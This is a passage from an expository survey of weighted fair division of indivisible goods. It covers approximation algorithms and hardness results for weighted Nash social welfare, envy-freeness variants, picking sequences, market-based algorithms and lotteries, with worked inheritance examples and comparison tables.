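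Drawing goods independently can lower even the average value when goods are substitutes. Suppose Ben needs one car, and the LP gives him exactly one of ten cars, each with probability 1/10. If he instead got each car independently with probability 1/10, he would have none with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. With $n$ cars, each with probability $1/n$, this probability approaches $1/e \approx 0.37$ as $n$ grows. Vondrák proved that no submodular valuation loses a larger share, so independent draws keep at least 63% of the value on average.

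As with additive valuations, the guarantee applies to each agent's expected logarithm separately, so it holds for any weights.

### From 233 to 3.56

Bei and colleagues reduced the factor to $3.56 + \varepsilon$ for any weights, which also improves on the factor of 4 for equal weights. They use the same LP but solve it more accurately. To find a bundle, they try every choice of its few most valuable goods and use the approximate method only for the rest, so the 37% loss affects only the less valuable goods.

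Bei and colleagues also changed which goods count as large. Suppose the LP gives Ben a house and a car with probability 1/2, and a lamp and a rug otherwise. He values them at 100, 50, 5 and 4, and a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. Under the old definition, the large goods are the house and the lamp, although the car, which counts as small, is worth ten times as much as the lamp. Under the new definition, the large goods are Ben's most valuable unit of goods across all bundles, here half the house and half the car. Every large good is then worth at least as much as every small one. Ben is certain to receive a large good worth at least 50, and random variation in goods worth 5 or less hardly changes his utility.

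This ranking requires a value for each good, but under a submodular valuation a good's contribution depends on what else is in the bundle. Bei and colleagues therefore build each bundle by repeatedly adding the good that contributes most, and they record each contribution. For the proof, they replace the agent's valuation with one that adds these contributions within each bundle. This replacement leaves the LP's value unchanged and never overestimates the value of the rounded allocation. Its simpler form allows tighter bounds on how far a utility can fall below its average.

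In the typical case, the analysis gives a factor of

$$1 + \Big(\frac{e}{e-1}\Big)^2 \approx 3.50.$$

The 1 comes from the large goods. On the small goods, the algorithm loses one factor of $e/(e-1)$ when it solves the LP and another when it rounds the solution. The hardest case, in which the more accurate search did not cover a few fairly valuable small goods, raises the bound to 3.56. Bei and colleagues used a computer to solve the linear programs that establish this bound.

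Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni proved that achieving a factor below $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$ is NP-hard for submodular valuations, even with equal weights and a fixed number of agents. No polynomial-time algorithm for submodular valuations can therefore match the 1.445 for additive valuations unless P = NP. With additive valuations and a fixed number of agents, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. If the greatest possible geometric mean is 100, the best known algorithm for submodular valuations guarantees about 28, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 unless P = NP.

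Better rounding of the same LP could close only part of this gap. Bei and colleagues show that the LP's integrality gap for unequal weights is between 1.617 and 3.45.

### Subadditive valuations and the entropy of the weights

In *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023), Shahar Dobzinski and three co-authors used demand queries to obtain a constant-factor approximation for subadditive valuations and equal weights. This shows that a constant factor is possible, but the constant is about 375,000, so the result gives almost no practical guarantee.

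In November 2026, Chen and colleagues gave an algorithm for any weights. Its factor is a constant times

$$\Gamma(w) = \exp\Big(\frac{\ln n - H(w)}{2}\Big), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i .$$

$H(w)$ is the entropy of the weights, and $\ln n - H(w)$ is the relative entropy $D$ from Brown and co-authors' factor for additive valuations. The number $e^{H(w)}$ measures how many agents effectively share the weight, and $\Gamma(w)$ is the square root of $n$ divided by that number. For 100 agents, with any weight outside the largest share divided equally, the values are:

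| Weights | Entropy | Effective number of agents | $\Gamma(w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4.61 | 100 | 1 |
| One agent has half | 2.99 | 19.9 | 2.2 |
| One agent has 99% | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9.5 |

$\Gamma(w)$ never exceeds $\sqrt n$, which is 10 here. The best earlier approximation factor for unequal weights was on the order of $n$. The guarantee is much weaker than one might infer from the table, because one step of the proof alone contributes a further factor of 14.

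Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models supplied the main algorithmic ideas. The human researchers' only direct contribution to the mathematical constructions was a hard instance for XOS valuations.

### Heads and tails

The algorithm divides each possible bundle into a head, which is its most valuable single good, and a tail, which is everything else. It then works as follows:

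1. Use demand queries to solve the configuration LP up to a constant factor.
2. Match every agent with one head at random, following the LP's probabilities.
3. Independently, choose a bundle for each agent at random and divide the tails so that no two agents get the same good. With constant probability, an agent keeps a constant fraction of the chosen tail's value.
4. Repeat the third step several times, with each good available in only one randomly chosen round. Later rounds get fewer goods, but they give unlucky agents another chance.
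5. Take any good that the matching has given out as a head away from the other agents' tails.

The repeated rounds keep the average loss in the logarithm constant. This is because the chance that an agent has failed in every round so far shrinks geometrically, while the logarithm of what the agent can get in a later round falls by only a fixed amount each time.

The weights begin to matter in the last step. The LP uses each good at most once in total, so if a good is a head with total probability $b$, it can be in tails with total probability at most $1-b$. A good that the matching nearly always takes is therefore rarely part of a tail. The matching also takes at most $n$ goods, one for each agent. Chen and colleagues use these two facts to show that if $r_i$ is the factor by which agent $i$'s utility falls, the sum of the squares $r_i^2$ is, roughly, at most a constant $C$ times $n$.

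This limit treats all agents alike, so the damage may be concentrated on the agents with the most weight. The weighted geometric mean falls by $\prod_i r_i^{w_i}$, and for a given sum of squares this is largest when $r_i^2 = C n w_i$. The loss is then

$$\prod_i (C n w_i)^{w_i/2} = \sqrt{C}\,\prod_i (n w_i)^{w_i/2} = \sqrt{C}\;\Gamma(w).$$

With equal weights, every agent loses the same constant factor. If one agent has almost all the weight, that agent may lose a factor on the order of $\sqrt n$, and the other agents' losses hardly affect the weighted Nash welfare.

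### Ten chairs that do not match

No other way of rounding the configuration LP can do better by more than a constant factor. Chen and colleagues prove this with instances like one where Ann and 90 other heirs divide ten sets of ten chairs. Ann wants matching chairs, so she values a bundle at one tenth of the number of chairs in its largest matching group. This valuation is XOS, with one clause for each set. The other heirs each want only one chair, which must come from a particular set, and each set has nine such heirs.

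In the LP, Ann can have each complete set with probability 1/10, and each other heir can have each chair in the relevant set with probability 1/10. The probabilities for each chair add up to 1, and everyone always has a utility of 1.

In a real allocation, the nine heirs for each set must each get a chair, or the product is zero. That leaves Ann with one chair from each of the ten sets. No two match, so her utility is 1/10. If she has nearly all the weight, the LP overestimates the optimum by a factor of almost 10, slightly more than the square root of the number of heirs. With equal weights, the factor is only $10^{1/91} \approx 1.03$.

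If Ann's valuation were submodular, she could not lose so much, because one chair chosen at random from each set would be worth, on average, at least 63% of the average value of a complete set. But under XOS valuations, goods may be valuable only in particular combinations, and the competing heirs can break up every combination.

For less extreme weights, Chen and colleagues give each heavy agent $i$ a separate group of about $\sqrt{n w_i/2}$ sets and use light agents as the competitors. Multiplying the losses gives a gap of at least $\Gamma(w)/\sqrt 8$ for any weights, which matches their algorithm's factor up to a constant.

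### A hidden set of chairs

An algorithm that does not use the configuration LP might still avoid this loss. Chen and colleagues rule out most of the possible improvement by constructing an example with a hidden better allocation. They increase the number of sets and secretly choose one chair from each. They also add a clause to Ann's valuation so that she values these secret chairs together as well. The other heirs still leave her only one chair from each set, but if those are the secret chairs, her utility is 1/5. If each set has $L$ chairs, an algorithm without access to the secret choice will almost certainly leave her with utility less than $2/L$.

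Value queries rarely reveal the secret, because the extra clause affects Ann's reply only if the secret chairs in a bundle are worth more to her than the bundle's largest matching group. A bundle chosen without knowing the secret would need at least about five times as many secret chairs as expected by chance. Similar calculations cover demand queries and queries that return the clause determining a bundle's value. Even after any fixed power of $n$ queries, the replies have almost certainly revealed nothing about the secret.

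It follows that no algorithm with polynomially many queries in $n$ can guarantee a factor below a constant times

$$\frac{\Gamma(w)}{\sqrt{\ln n}}.$$

This holds however much the algorithm computes between queries, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP. Unequal weights thus worsen the approximation by at most a constant factor for submodular valuations, where the guarantee of 3.56 holds for all weights, but they can worsen it by a factor of nearly $\sqrt n$ for XOS and subadditive ones.

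With the constants in the theorem and a limit of $n^2$ queries, the bound exceeds 1 only when there are about half a million agents or more, even if one of them has nearly all the weight. With equal weights, it does not rule out any approximation factor. Other results that Chen and colleagues cite show that, with equal weights, achieving any constant factor below 1.58 for XOS valuations or below 2 for subadditive ones requires exponentially many queries.

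The secret chairs also stay hidden only because the algorithm cannot read Ann's valuation directly. If she wrote down her clauses, the list would include those chairs. The query bound therefore does not rule out a better algorithm for agents whose preferences fit into a short written list.

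## Fairness guarantees that can be had in reasonable time

An approximation algorithm keeps the weighted geometric mean of the utilities close to its maximum, but it may do so at one agent's expense. Suppose the weights sum to 1 and the algorithm's allocation matches the optimum except that agent $i$ is worse off. If the approximation factor is $c$, agent $i$'s utility can be lower by a factor of $c^{1/w_i}$. The share of the optimal utility that may remain depends heavily on the agent's weight:

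| Agent's weight | Remaining utility, factor 1.445 | Remaining utility, factor 1.076 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48% | 86% |
| 1/10 | 2.5% | 48% |
| 1/100 | $e^{-36.8}$, about $10^{-16}$ | 0.07% |

The best algorithms for additive valuations guarantee a factor of 1.445 for any weights. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.076 unless P = NP, so better algorithms would not solve the problem for agents with small weights. The problem also arises when claims are equal, since each of a hundred equal heirs has a weight of 1/100. If such an heir divides 1,000 points among the goods, a fall in the value of the heir's share from 900 points to 1 lowers the weighted geometric mean by only about 7%.

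### Repairing envy one good at a time

MWNW allocations satisfy WWEF1, but approximately optimal ones may not. If every agent has positive utility, we can restore the guarantee by moving goods between agents. Whenever a pair of agents violates WWEF1, we can use the proof for MWNW to find a good whose transfer raises the weighted product. We move that good and repeat until no violation remains. Each move raises the product, so the final allocation keeps the approximation factor.

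To bound the number of transfers, suppose that all weights and values are whole numbers, the weights sum to $W$, and nobody values all the goods together at more than $V$. As before, let $a$ be agent $i$'s value for its own bundle, $b$ its value for $j$'s bundle, and $x$ its value for the good that moves. If $w_i \ge w_j$, a violation means that $w_i(b-x)$ exceeds $w_j a$ by at least 1. Putting this into the earlier bound shows that the transfer multiplies the product by at least

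$$1 + \frac{x}{ab} \ge 1 + \frac{4}{V^2},$$

because $x \ge 1$ and $a + b \le V$. The case $w_i < w_j$ gives the same bound. An allocation with a factor of $e^{1/e}$ starts with a product at most $e^{W/e}$ times below the maximum, so the repair needs at most about $WV^2/(4e)$ transfers. For two heirs with weights 2 and 1 who each divide 1,000 points, that is about 276,000, which a computer can handle easily.

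This bound is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in how many digits they have. Adding one digit to everyone's values makes the bound a hundred times larger.

A common way to avoid this growth is to ignore small gains. The local search of Garg, Husić and colleagues makes a transfer only if it raises the weighted geometric mean by a factor of more than $1 + \varepsilon/(2m)$. With 1,000 identical coins and $\varepsilon = 1$, the threshold is 0.05%. If Ann has 600 coins and Ben, who has an equal claim, has 400, moving one coin from Ann to Ben would raise the mean by only about 0.04%. The search would stop there, even though 200 coins would have to be removed from Ann's share before Ben stopped envying her.

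The repair does not guarantee Pareto optimality either, because it never swaps goods. As in the car and piano example, two heirs may each hold the good they like less without violating WWEF1.

### Algorithms that combine welfare and fairness

For additive valuations, the matching algorithm of Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni guarantees a factor of $2n$ for any weights, and its allocations are also envy-free up to one good (EF1). It works as follows:

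1. For each agent, add up the values of all goods except that agent's $2n$ favourites. A fraction $1/n$ of this total is a cautious estimate of what the agent will get in later rounds.
2. Give each agent one good so that the weighted product is as large as possible, counting the estimate as part of each agent's utility.
3. Give each agent one more good in the same way, now counting the goods the agent already holds, and repeat until no goods remain.

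The estimate prevents an early mistake. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a villa, which Ann values slightly more, and there are hundreds of small goods that only Ann wants. Ben gets the villa if the estimate is used, but without it Ann would get the villa and later the small goods too.

The allocation is EF1 for the same reason as when agents take turns picking. But this version of EF1 ignores the weights. If Ann has weight 10, Ben has weight 1 and they share 15 identical bottles, Ann gets eight and Ben gets seven. Ann therefore gets 0.8 bottles per unit of weight, while Ben gets 7.

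A stricter standard for equal weights is envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), which requires that removing any single good from another agent's bundle, even the least valuable, would end the envy. An heir therefore cannot receive both a house and a lamp if another heir would still envy the house alone, even if removing the house would end the envy. Half-EFX requires each agent to value their own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's bundle after any one good is removed from it.

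Garg, Husić and colleagues give a polynomial-time procedure that turns any allocation into a half-EFX one and lowers the geometric mean by at most half. It requires equal weights and works for all subadditive valuations. It achieves an approximation factor of $8 + \varepsilon$ for submodular valuations when started from their $4+\varepsilon$ approximation, and about 2.89 for additive valuations when started from the best algorithm for that case. They report that Michal Feldman, Simon Mauras and Tomasz Ponitka later proved that a half-EFX allocation with at least two thirds of the original geometric mean always exists.

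### Weighted envy-freeness up to any good

With unequal weights, an EFX allocation may not exist even for two agents. Suppose Ann has weight 6, Ben has weight 5, and they inherit two identical cars and two identical clocks.

| | Each car | Each clock |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (weight 6) | 10 | 1 |
| Ben (weight 5) | 10 | 3 |

Each heir needs a car, because two clocks are worth too little compared with two cars, even after removing one car. If Ann also gets both clocks, Ben compares his $10/5 = 2$ with her $13/6 \approx 2.17$ after removing a clock from her bundle. If Ben gets a clock, Ann has at most $11/6 \approx 1.83$, while Ben's car alone counts as $10/5 = 2$ for her after removing a clock from his bundle.

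In *Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods or Chores with Entitlements*, Hajiaghayi, Springer and Yami (2023) construct a worse case with two agents and four goods. In every allocation, some agent gets at most 78.6% of what weighted EFX requires. The figure in their three-agent example is 79.5%.

Weighted EFX allocations exist in some cases. If all agents have the same additive valuation, we can find one by handing out the goods from most to least valuable, each to the agent who has the least value per unit of weight so far. This works because nobody envied that agent before the latest good arrived, and that good is the least valuable in the bundle. Hajiaghayi and colleagues state that a weighted EFX allocation also exists whenever agents rank the goods in the same order, but the example with cars and clocks is a counterexample, since Ann and Ben rank the goods in the same order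 there.

Another case is two agents, one with $k$ times the weight of the other, where $k$ is a whole number. The agent with the larger weight divides the goods into $k+1$ bundles as evenly as possible, the other agent picks one, and the first keeps the rest. Suppose Ann has weight 10, Ben has weight 1, and there are 15 bottles. Ann makes four bundles of two bottles and seven of one, Ben takes a bundle of two, and Ann keeps the other 13 bottles. For yes-or-no valuations and any number of agents, *Understanding EFX Allocations* (2025) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an allocation that is weighted EFX and Pareto optimal.

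### Taking turns according to weight

If fairness is the main goal, there is no need to maximise a product first. In a weighted picking sequence, agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining good, and those with larger weights get more turns. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong fix a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and compare the agents by their scores before each turn. If agent $i$ already holds $t_i$ goods, the score is

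$$\frac{t_i + 1 - x}{w_i},$$

and whoever has the lowest score picks next. For additive valuations, the result always satisfies WEF$(x, 1-x)$. The agents never have to put numbers on the goods.

For $x = 1$, the next turn goes to the agent with the fewest picks per unit of weight. With 15 identical bottles, Ann's weight of 10 and Ben's of 1, the turns are as follows if Ann goes first in a tie:

| Turns | Who picks | Ann's total | Ben's total |
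|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 1 |
| 3–12 | Ann | 11 | 1 |
| 13 | Ben | 11 | 2 |
| 14–15 | Ann | 13 | 2 |

This allocation satisfies WEF1, unlike the MWNW allocation, in which Ben gets one bottle. Ben gets a second bottle whenever $x$ is above 2/3. At $x = 1/2$, the sequence follows Webster's method. Ben makes only the sixth pick and Ann makes all the others, so Ben again gets one bottle.

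The guarantee follows from the order of the turns. Just after agent $j$ picks, the rule ensures that

$$\frac{t_i + 1 - x}{w_i} \ge \frac{t_j - x}{w_j},$$

which is WEF$(x, 1-x)$ when every good is worth 1. To extend this to other values, Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues use a picture for $x = 1$. Each time $i$ picks, $i$ gets a bucket containing one unit of water. Each time $j$ picks after the first time, $j$ gets an empty bucket that holds $w_i/w_j$ units. Agent $i$ may pour water only into buckets that $j$ receives later, since $i$ likes each of its own picks at least as much as any good $j$ takes afterwards. The order of turns guarantees enough water to fill all of $j$'s buckets. Agent $i$'s bundle is therefore worth at least $w_i/w_j$ times $j$'s bundle without its first good.

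The choice of $x$ matters most when goods are few. Carol had a 98% claim and her two cousins had 1% each, yet she got only the lamp under MWNW. With $x = 1$, everyone picks once before anyone picks twice, so she gets a painting if she goes first. With $x = 1/2$, she takes both paintings and the lamp, and her cousins get nothing. Lowering $x$ to $1/2$ hurts Ben in the example where Ann had weight 10 and he received only a lamp. With $x = 1$ he gets a painting, which he values at 1,000, but with $x = 1/2$ Ann takes everything, including the lamp, which is worthless to her.

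The sequence for $x = 1$ also guarantees each agent $1/n$ of the normalised maximin share, because Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong prove that every WEF1 allocation does. No rule can guarantee a larger fraction, and MWNW guarantees no positive fraction. But picking sequences can be wasteful, whether or not the weights are equal.

### Using prices to avoid waste

Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues achieve both WEF1 and Pareto optimality by adapting the market method that Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish designed for equal weights. Agents hold only goods that give them the most value per unit of price. The algorithm balances their spending, which is the total price of their goods divided by their weight. It can be illustrated with four goods:

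| | Car | Piano | Painting | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (weight 2) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben (weight 1) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

1. Give each good to the heir who values it most, at a price equal to that value. Ann holds the first three goods and spends $19/2 = 9.5$ per unit of weight, while Ben holds the clock and spends 1. Even without the car, Ann would spend 5.5, so Ben should get more.
2. No good can move to Ben yet, because the clock gives him 1 per unit of price and the piano only 5/6. Raise the price of the clock to 1.2, at which point both offer him the same value.
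3. Move the piano to Ben. He now spends 7.2 and Ann 6.5. Without the piano, Ben would spend only 1.2, so the algorithm stops.

Once every agent spends at least as much as any other agent would after losing one good, the price arguments used for divisible goods show that the allocation is WEF1 and Pareto optimal.

The running time is pseudo-polynomial in the values and the weights. For two agents, a faster method takes on the order of $m \log m$ steps. It sorts the goods by how much more Ann values them than Ben does, then gives her goods from the top of the list until she envies Ben by at most one good. The resulting allocation is Pareto optimal, WEF1 and WPROP1.

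Even this combination can treat an heir badly. Suppose Ann has weight 100 and values a house at 100 and a lamp at 1, while Ben has weight 1 and values them at 995 and 5. Ann likes the lamp relatively more than Ben does, so the method gives it to her first, and Ben gets the house. Ann's envy is limited to one good, because she would not envy Ben if the house were removed from his share. MWNW would give Ann the house and Ben the lamp.

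Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong left open in 2021 whether Pareto optimality is compatible with WEF$(x, 1-x)$ for $x < 1$. For yes-or-no valuations, the weighted harmonic rule provides both. Two later results come close for general additive valuations, and they cover chores as well as goods. Both use fractional Pareto optimality, which means that not even splitting the items could make someone better off and nobody worse off:

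- *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2025) combines it with a standard that lets an agent add one item to their own bundle, or remove one from it, before comparing. For goods, this resembles WEF$(0, 1)$.
- Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements*, combine it with WEF$(1, 1)$, under which moving one good from the envied bundle to the envious agent's must end the envy. When chores are included, they report, WEF1 itself can conflict with fractional Pareto optimality, even with equal weights.

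Neither theorem establishes WEF$(1/2, 1/2)$, the standard that Webster's method satisfies. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that EF1 and Pareto optimality can be incompatible when valuations are submodular rather than additive.

### Limiting each agent's shortfall

Other rules compare each agent's bundle with a target instead of with other bundles. The weighted egalitarian rule of Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong considers, for each agent,

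$$\frac{u_i(A_i)}{u_i(M)} - \frac{w_i}{W},$$

the fraction of the estate's value that the agent receives minus the fraction due. It makes the smallest of these differences as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. When all goods are identical, the rule meets both quotas. For the four gold coins and the heirs with weights 8, 1, 1 and 1, it gives the first heir three coins, where MWNW gave her one. She is due 2.91.

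The rule is Pareto optimal, because any improvement would raise some differences and lower none. But it is as hard to compute as MWNW. For two heirs with equal weights and the same valuation, it finds an even split whenever one exists, so computing it solves the Partition problem. In the example with two paintings, it still leaves Ben with the lamp, because he is then only 9 percentage points short of his due, whereas Ann would be 41 points short of hers if he got a painting.

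A polynomial-time algorithm by Babaioff and colleagues guarantees every agent at least 3/5 of their AnyPrice share. It simulates a bidding game in which agent $i$ has a budget $b_i$, equal to their fraction of the total weight. In each round, the highest bidder takes any goods they want and pays the bid for each one. An agent with the right strategy gets at least the larger of 3/5 and $1/(2-b_i)$ of their AnyPrice share, however the others bid.

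Carol's 98% claim guarantees her about 98% of her AnyPrice share of 1,001, so she must get at least one painting. Ben is guaranteed nothing because his AnyPrice share is zero.

### Lotteries over allocations

If Ann and Ben inherit a single house, every deterministic rule leaves one of them with nothing. A lottery can still be fair on average, for example by giving Ann the house with probability 2/3 if her claim is twice Ben's. With many goods, each possible outcome should also be reasonably fair, which rules out a lottery that gives everything to one heir.

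Hoefer and colleagues achieve both in strongly polynomial time. Each agent "eats" their favourite remaining good at a speed equal to their weight, sharing it with any other agents eating it. When nothing is left, the fraction of each good that an agent has eaten becomes their probability of receiving it. The algorithm then splits these probabilities into a lottery over whole allocations. For every $k$, the number of goods an agent receives from their $k$ favourites is the expected number rounded up or down. The lottery is weighted envy-free on average, and every outcome satisfies WPROP1 and WEF$(1, 1)$. With the 15 bottles, Ben gets two with probability 4/11 and one otherwise, which averages to his quota of 1.36.

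The outcomes cannot always satisfy WEF1 as well. If three states with weights 4, 1 and 1 share three seats, a lottery that is fair on average must give them 2, 1/2 and 1/2 seats in expectation, but the only WEF1 allocation gives each state one seat. Hoefer and colleagues prove that no stronger standard of the form WEF$(x, y)$ is compatible with weighted envy-freeness on average. Lin and colleagues extend the positive result to mixtures of goods and chores.

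*Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (2026) gives a general condition under which such lotteries exist. Suppose that, however the utilities are rescaled, some allocation with a given property can be made weighted envy-free by suitable payments to the agents. Then some lottery over allocations with that property is weighted envy-free on average, without any payments.

The fractional optimum of weighted Nash welfare can also supply the probabilities for a lottery over whole allocations. In the two-field example, where Ann has weight 3 and Ben has weight 1, Ann always gets X and has a 1/4 chance of getting Y. Their expected utilities are 2.25 and 1.5, as in the divisible case, so weighted proportionality and weighted envy-freeness both hold exactly on average. Every outcome is Pareto optimal, because agents receive only goods that offer them the best value at the market prices.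 Every outcome also satisfies WPROP1 and a weaker form of WEF$(1, 1)$, in which the added good may come from anywhere. The lottery avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the best whole allocation. Its drawback is that Ben has a 1/4 chance of getting nothing, and because an estate is divided only once, no later draw can compensate him.

### How the rules compare

The guarantees below hold for additive valuations and any weights. The quotas apply when all goods are identical. The lotteries are exactly weighted envy-free and weighted proportional on average, and the table lists the guarantees that every outcome of a lottery satisfies.

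| Rule | Envy | Proportionality | Quotas | Pareto optimal | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWNW | WWEF1 | Fails WPROP$(x,1-x)$ for every $x$ | Neither | Yes | NP-hard |
| Approximate optimum after repair | WWEF1 | No guarantee | Neither | Not always | Pseudo-polynomial |
| Picking sequence, $x=1$ | WEF1 | WPROP$(1,0)$ | Upper | Not always | Polynomial |
| Picking sequence, $x=1/2$ | WEF$(1/2,1/2)$ | WPROP$(1/2,1/2)$ | Neither | Not always | Polynomial |
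| Picking sequence, $x=0$ | WEF$(0,1)$ | WPROP1 | Lower | Not always | Polynomial |
| Market algorithm | WEF1 | WPROP$(1,0)$ | Upper | Yes | Pseudo-polynomial |
| Weighted egalitarian rule | Fails WEF$(x,1-x)$ for every $x$ | Smallest possible worst shortfall | Both | Yes | NP-hard |
| Bidding game | No guarantee | At least 3/5 of the AnyPrice share | Neither | No guarantee | Polynomial |
| Eating lottery | WEF$(1,1)$ | WPROP1 | Both | Not always | Polynomial |
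| Lottery from the fractional Nash optimum | Weaker form of WEF$(1,1)$ | WPROP1 | Both | Yes | Polynomial |
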